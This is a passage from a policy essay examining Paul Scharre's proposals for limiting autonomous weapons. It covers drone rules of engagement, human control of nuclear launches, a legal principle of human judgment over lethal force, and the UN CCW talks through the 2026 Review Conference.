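Horowitz and Scharre reply that other states can observe how a drone behaves even if they cannot read its code. They can see that a drone boat has opened fire, for example. This gives the rules an advantage over the two bans, which depend on what a weapon's software would allow it to do.

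But watching a drone reveals only how it behaves in situations that have already arisen. Two navies might see their boats pass each other peacefully a hundred times and still not know how either boat would react to a false report of gunfire. An overnight software update could also make that record irrelevant. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no rules by which to shame the offender, which is a reason to have rules even if some states might cheat.

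In one respect, uncrewed boats are better suited to such an agreement than crewed warships, because a navy that programs an empty boat to wait for the enemy to shoot first risks losing the boat but not the lives of a crew.

More capable AI may not solve the problem of judgment. Scharre told Carnegie Council that newer systems might eventually be able to follow broad guidance, as people do. A drone with that much discretion would handle unusual situations better, but rivals would find it harder to predict, and the rules are mainly meant to make behavior predictable. The objection about software therefore weakens the rule on proportionate return fire more than the rule against firing first, which takes much less judgment to apply.

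### Shared testing practice

Better testing could prevent some of the errors that the rules cannot handle, such as software that mistakes debris for gunfire. States may be tempted to cut testing short if they think a rival is about to deploy a similar weapon. In 2024, Scharre recommended that the United States share its best practices for testing military AI with other countries. The United States already explains how it reviews the legality of new weapons without publishing its reviews of particular weapons, and he thought it could do the same for testing.

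The drawback is that a rival that learns to test its weapons properly will also have weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this and suggest sharing general procedures while withholding technical details. Speaking to Carnegie Council, Scharre cited the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. He said the United States shared this technology with competitors so that a rogue Soviet commander could not use a bomb. The comparison is imperfect because testing a drone's sensors may improve its aim, while a lock does not make a bomb more effective.

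### Human control of nuclear weapons

Scharre also proposed an agreement to keep nuclear weapons under strict human control. The United States and Britain both committed to this in 2022. Scharre wanted them to persuade the other nuclear powers to do the same, ideally through an agreement among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Scharre's main example of the danger is a false alarm in September 1983, which he described to 80,000 Hours. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, so he told his superiors it was malfunctioning. An automatic system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

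Banning systems that guarantee retaliation might increase the danger in some crises. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want such a system, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that the guarantee could make leaders less likely to launch in response to an uncertain warning.

The wording of an agreement would also matter, because Russia could promise to keep humans in control without giving up Perimeter, a Soviet-built system that Russian officials said in 2018 was still operational. Once activated, Perimeter would look for signs of a nuclear attack and, if the leadership did not respond, pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a bunker, who would still make the final decision.

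In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre called a public statement on nuclear launches a minimum step and took the silence of Russia and China as a bad sign for more ambitious steps. China moved a little in November 2024, when the White House announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

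### What governments have agreed

The widest written commitment is the nonbinding political declaration on military AI that the United States led in 2023. More than 50 governments had joined by February 2024, but Russia and China had not. Scharre welcomed the declaration's principles, especially on testing, but noted that it does not meaningfully restrict anti-personnel autonomous weapons or autonomy in nuclear operations. It also has no rules for encounters between drones, and the states most likely to have such encounters with American forces have not joined.

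The United States and China have begun to deal with AI incidents directly. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments then published nearly identical statements announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

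This resembles the hotline Horowitz and Scharre proposed, but without the rules of behaviour. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The definition may need to go beyond weapons. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about an American analyst who used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the error. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, the chatbot's error was in the intelligence, and a rule about holding fire would not have prevented it.

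After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement would be more ambitious than the September commitments, but both governments had put those in writing, whereas Bessent gave an oral account after returning from the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's account also leaves open what an armed drone should do when jamming cuts it off from the humans who are supposed to be involved.

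## A general principle of human judgment over lethal force

Scharre's fourth option is for states to adopt a common standard for the part a person must play in any use of lethal force. Governments can agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions without agreeing on what those humans must do, and the standard is meant to settle that. It would not ban any weapon by name, and states would apply it to new weapons as they appeared.

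Scharre focused on the human role because he expected any limit based on technology to go out of date. In his *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), he used the game of Go to show how quickly technology changes. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the top human player, on 30 million human moves. About a year and a half later, a new version learned without any human games, and after three days of playing against itself it beat the 2016 version 100 games to nil. Scharre thought states that renounced a technology might give up something that could make war more humane, but he didn't want them to rush ahead blindly. "The technology changes, but the human stays the same," he told the delegates. He asked them which decisions people should still make in war if they had every technology they could imagine.

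### The legal argument

Scharre bases the principle on the laws of war, an argument he set out most fully in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), which he adapted from his book for the ICRC's blog. Those laws do not specify what role humans must play in decisions to kill, but they impose duties on people, not machines. The ICRC told the UN's expert group in 2017 that nobody can transfer these duties to a machine or a computer program. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also says the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons".

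It follows that whoever launches a weapon, or orders the launch, must make sure that the attack is lawful. They must attack only military targets, avoid harm to civilians that would be excessive for the military advantage, and take precautions to spare them. Nobody can apply these rules to an attack without knowing something about it. And a judgment made at launch is worth little if the weapon can go on to do things that the person never considered. Scharre concludes that the law already requires three things:

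1. A human judges whether the attack is lawful.
2. That person has enough specific information about the targets, the weapon, the environment and the context to make the judgment.
3. The weapon's autonomy has limits in space, time, possible targets and means of attack.

The principle would not require a person to approve every target. The Geneva Conventions define an attack as "acts of violence against the adversary", and Scharre takes the plural to mean that one attack can include many strikes. A commander could therefore approve a single attack in which an autonomous weapon finds and destroys several radars. A 1987 ICRC commentary describes an attack as an operation "limited in time and place", so Scharre thinks it would make no sense to call months of fighting one attack. But he draws no line between half an hour and several months, so an army could give its weapons more freedom by defining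 its attacks more broadly.

One can also accept Scharre's premise and still let the machine decide a great deal. The same passage of the Pentagon's manual allows for weapons that make "factual determinations", including whether to fire. The disputable step in his argument is that a person who is responsible for an attack must therefore know some minimum about it.

### An invented attack on enemy radars

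Suppose a commander is under shellfire and wants to destroy the radars that direct the enemy's artillery. That morning, scouts saw two of them in a stretch of farmland that the villagers have fled. She releases a loitering munition that recognises the signal of this type of radar. It can search only that farmland, and after 30 minutes it disarms itself and crashes. She expects jamming to cut her link to the munition soon after launch.

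She does not know which radar the munition will hit, or exactly where, and Scharre's principle does not require her to. If one radar moves within the area, or a third arrives, her judgment still holds because she allowed for both possibilities.

Other changes would make her judgment lapse. If the timer failed and the munition was still flying two hours later, the villagers might have returned. If a navigation error took it over a nearby town, she would know nothing about the people living around any radar it found there. If a technician had loaded the wrong target list, the munition might attack a civilian weather radar that she had never considered. Her judgment would also lapse if her own troops captured a radar and left it running.

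The principle is harder to apply if a column of refugees stops beside a radar ten minutes after launch. The munition is still within its limits, but the attack may now be disproportionate, and the commander cannot recall the weapon even if she learns about the refugees. The principle therefore depends mostly on the limits she sets before launch, which have to be tight enough to make such a change unlikely. Thirty minutes of searching over empty farmland might be acceptable, but the two and a half hours that a Harpy can search would be much harder to justify over a populated district. Scharre leaves the numbers "open for debate".

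### Whether the principle is clear enough

The principle doesn't fully meet Scharre's condition that a rule must provide a clear focal point, because information and time limits are matters of degree. In *Army of None*, he complained that "meaningful human control" was even vaguer than the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but a few pages later he listed it among several phrases that seemed to express the idea behind his own principle. He had told the UN in 2017 that the specific term mattered less than the reasons for wanting humans involved. By 2024, he was using the campaigners' word "meaningful" himself, and suggested that it applies to control only if the weapon has limits on where it operates, for how long, and what it may attack.

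His version is still more useful than the bare phrase because he specifies what a commander has to know and what the limits have to cover. An official reviewing a new drone could ask whether its operators can restrict where and for how long it searches, and reject the drone if they can't.

Scharre also replies that many established rules are open to interpretation. The proportionality rule does not specify how many civilian deaths are too many, and the ban on unnecessary suffering does not list the weapons that cause it, but he thinks both still have value. This is a good defence of the principle as a standard within an army, where a lawyer can use an imprecise rule to challenge a bad plan.

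It is a weak defence of the principle as a restraint between enemies, which is what Scharre's conditions were meant to test. In the history he recounts, limits on how militaries may use a weapon mostly collapsed in war, and the principle is such a limit. An enemy would also struggle to detect violations. It could examine a destroyed radar and perhaps work out how long the munition had been circling, but it could not tell what the commander knew when she launched the munition.

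The principle does best on military usefulness because armies could keep nearly all their weapons. Scharre calls it a "common starting point" for evaluating new technology and admits that it would not specify which weapons states may have.

### Whether human judgment is good enough

Heller (2023) disputes the picture of human soldiers behind most criticism of autonomous weapons. He argues that critics imagine soldiers who perceive the world accurately and understand it rationally, and then fault machines for falling short. A post on the ICRC's blog (2018) raises the related question of whether the law should give the victims of war the best protection possible or only the best "humanly possible". If machines someday judged attacks better than people do, a rule that reserved the judgment for people could lead to avoidable deaths.

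*Army of None* describes cases in which human control prevented a mistaken attack and others in which it did not. Over Serbia in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a missile towards a suspected radar when they saw the outline of a church on their screen. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer diverted the missile into an empty field. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries with human crews shot down two friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an Army researcher, blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Scharre concluded that people can exercise real judgment only if they have suitable training and displays, and a culture that holds them responsible. His three elements cover the information but not the training or the culture, so a badly prepared crew could formally satisfy them.

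Here too, Scharre can reply that armies may automate the rest of an attack and still leave the decision to a person. But he also asks which decisions machines should not make even if they could make them well. For a reader who cares only about the number of people wrongly killed, there may be no such decisions. The principle would then rest on the current limits of machines, the kind of basis Scharre wanted to avoid.

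### Why supporters of a ban object

In 2024 Scharre conceded that his principle would "legitimize" the use of autonomous weapons that followed its rules. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to ban them, because their strategy relies on stigma, and it is hard to stigmatise a weapon that an international agreement describes as acceptable. Manufacturers could advertise their products as compliant.

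The principle would also fail to satisfy O'Connell, who wants a person present at the decision to kill. The commander in the invented attack made her decision before the munition had found a target. On its own, the principle would also allow a weapon to find and attack people if a commander had good reason to believe that only enemy fighters were in the area. To address this, Scharre recommends a separate ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

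Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be properly accountable for an attack without meaningful human control, and calls for a binding treaty with rules to secure that control. For Scharre, a political declaration would be enough.

How much it matters that Scharre's principle could legitimize autonomous weapons depends on the alternative. Russia and the United States already maintain that existing law is sufficient, so their armies are not holding off on these weapons until a treaty permits them. Compared with the present situation, the principle would add limits. It would be a setback only if states might otherwise agree to a ban and keep to it.

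### The Pentagon's looser standard

Since 2012, the United States has had its own standard in Directive 3000.09, which Scharre's group drafted. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023.

The directive does not require a human in the loop to approve each target, though people often read the phrase that way. A commander can exercise the necessary judgment when deciding to use the weapon, and the appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not prohibit any type outright.

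Like the Pentagon's directive, Scharre's principle does not require a human in the loop, but it does require that the person have specific information about the particular attack and that the weapon have limits. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment and leaves the Pentagon to decide what counts as appropriate. It is also an internal policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress or other countries.

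In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, said handing over responsibility for lethal decisions was a "fairly bright line" that the military was unwilling to cross. The emphasis has since moved towards speed. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January 2026 on accelerating the military's use of AI. Faster adoption is compatible with the directive, but this government is unlikely to voluntarily adopt a stricter standard.

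### What the UN's expert group agreed

When Scharre wrote his book, he could report only an "early consensus" that the use of force requires some human involvement. No country had defended removing people altogether. In 2023, CCW members gave their expert group the more definite task of drafting, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument", without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty.

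The group spent much of the next three years on the human role. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a draft from November 2024 that would have prohibited weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The CCW expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) changed this to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In one revision, the chair moved the phrase from the part that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains. This made it look more like a new obligation.

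In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) commented on the draft of the group's final report. The draft required "human judgement and control" and listed specific measures for achieving it. It also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war demand. This is close to Scharre's argument that a commander must understand an attack and set bounds on it. The group, which includes Russia and the United States, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates.

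States still disagree about what they accepted. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Scharre could agree with both statements, since he derives his principle from existing law and does not ask a person to supervise every strike. But Türkiye also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

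Campaigners saw the loss of the word "meaningful" as a setback. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) published a programme for the September session that lists a discussion with a speaker from Stop Killer Robots, and its title includes the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". "Context-appropriate" resembles the Pentagon's term "appropriate" and leaves at least as much room for interpretation, so the listed measures may matter more than the adjective.

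### The 2026 Review Conference

The text then went to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work, 66 of them CCW members. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, described 128 states as taking part in the talks, so the 66 members were about half, which is not enough under a consensus rule.

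The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years, but did not settle whether those rules would be legally binding. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, which a diplomat from a country that supports new law called "disappointing but could have been much worse". Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026) reports warnings from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

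In 2018 Scharre counted only 22 states in favour of a ban, and he doubted the motives of most of them. He asked whether Cuba, Zimbabwe, Algeria and Pakistan really cared more about human rights than Canada, Norway or Switzerland, which had not backed a ban. In 2024 he put the number seeking a ban at around 30. Halfway through the 2026 conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

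These figures measure different things, because a binding treaty need not be a full ban. The ICRC, for example, wants a treaty that bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons and restricts others. The increase from 22 to 98 therefore shows that many governments want legal limits, not that support for a full ban has quadrupled. Scharre's suspicion about motives is harder to sustain for a group that includes about half the world's states. His other complaint still applies, because several of the countries most able to build these weapons remain opposed.

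Supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted in November 2023 to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons, and advocates of a ban hoped this would lead to a mandate for treaty negotiations. Scharre considers a ban meaningless without the major military powers, but that objection is weaker against the principle of human judgment. This is because an army gives up little by making its commanders learn enough about each attack and set limits on the weapon, even if its enemies do neither.
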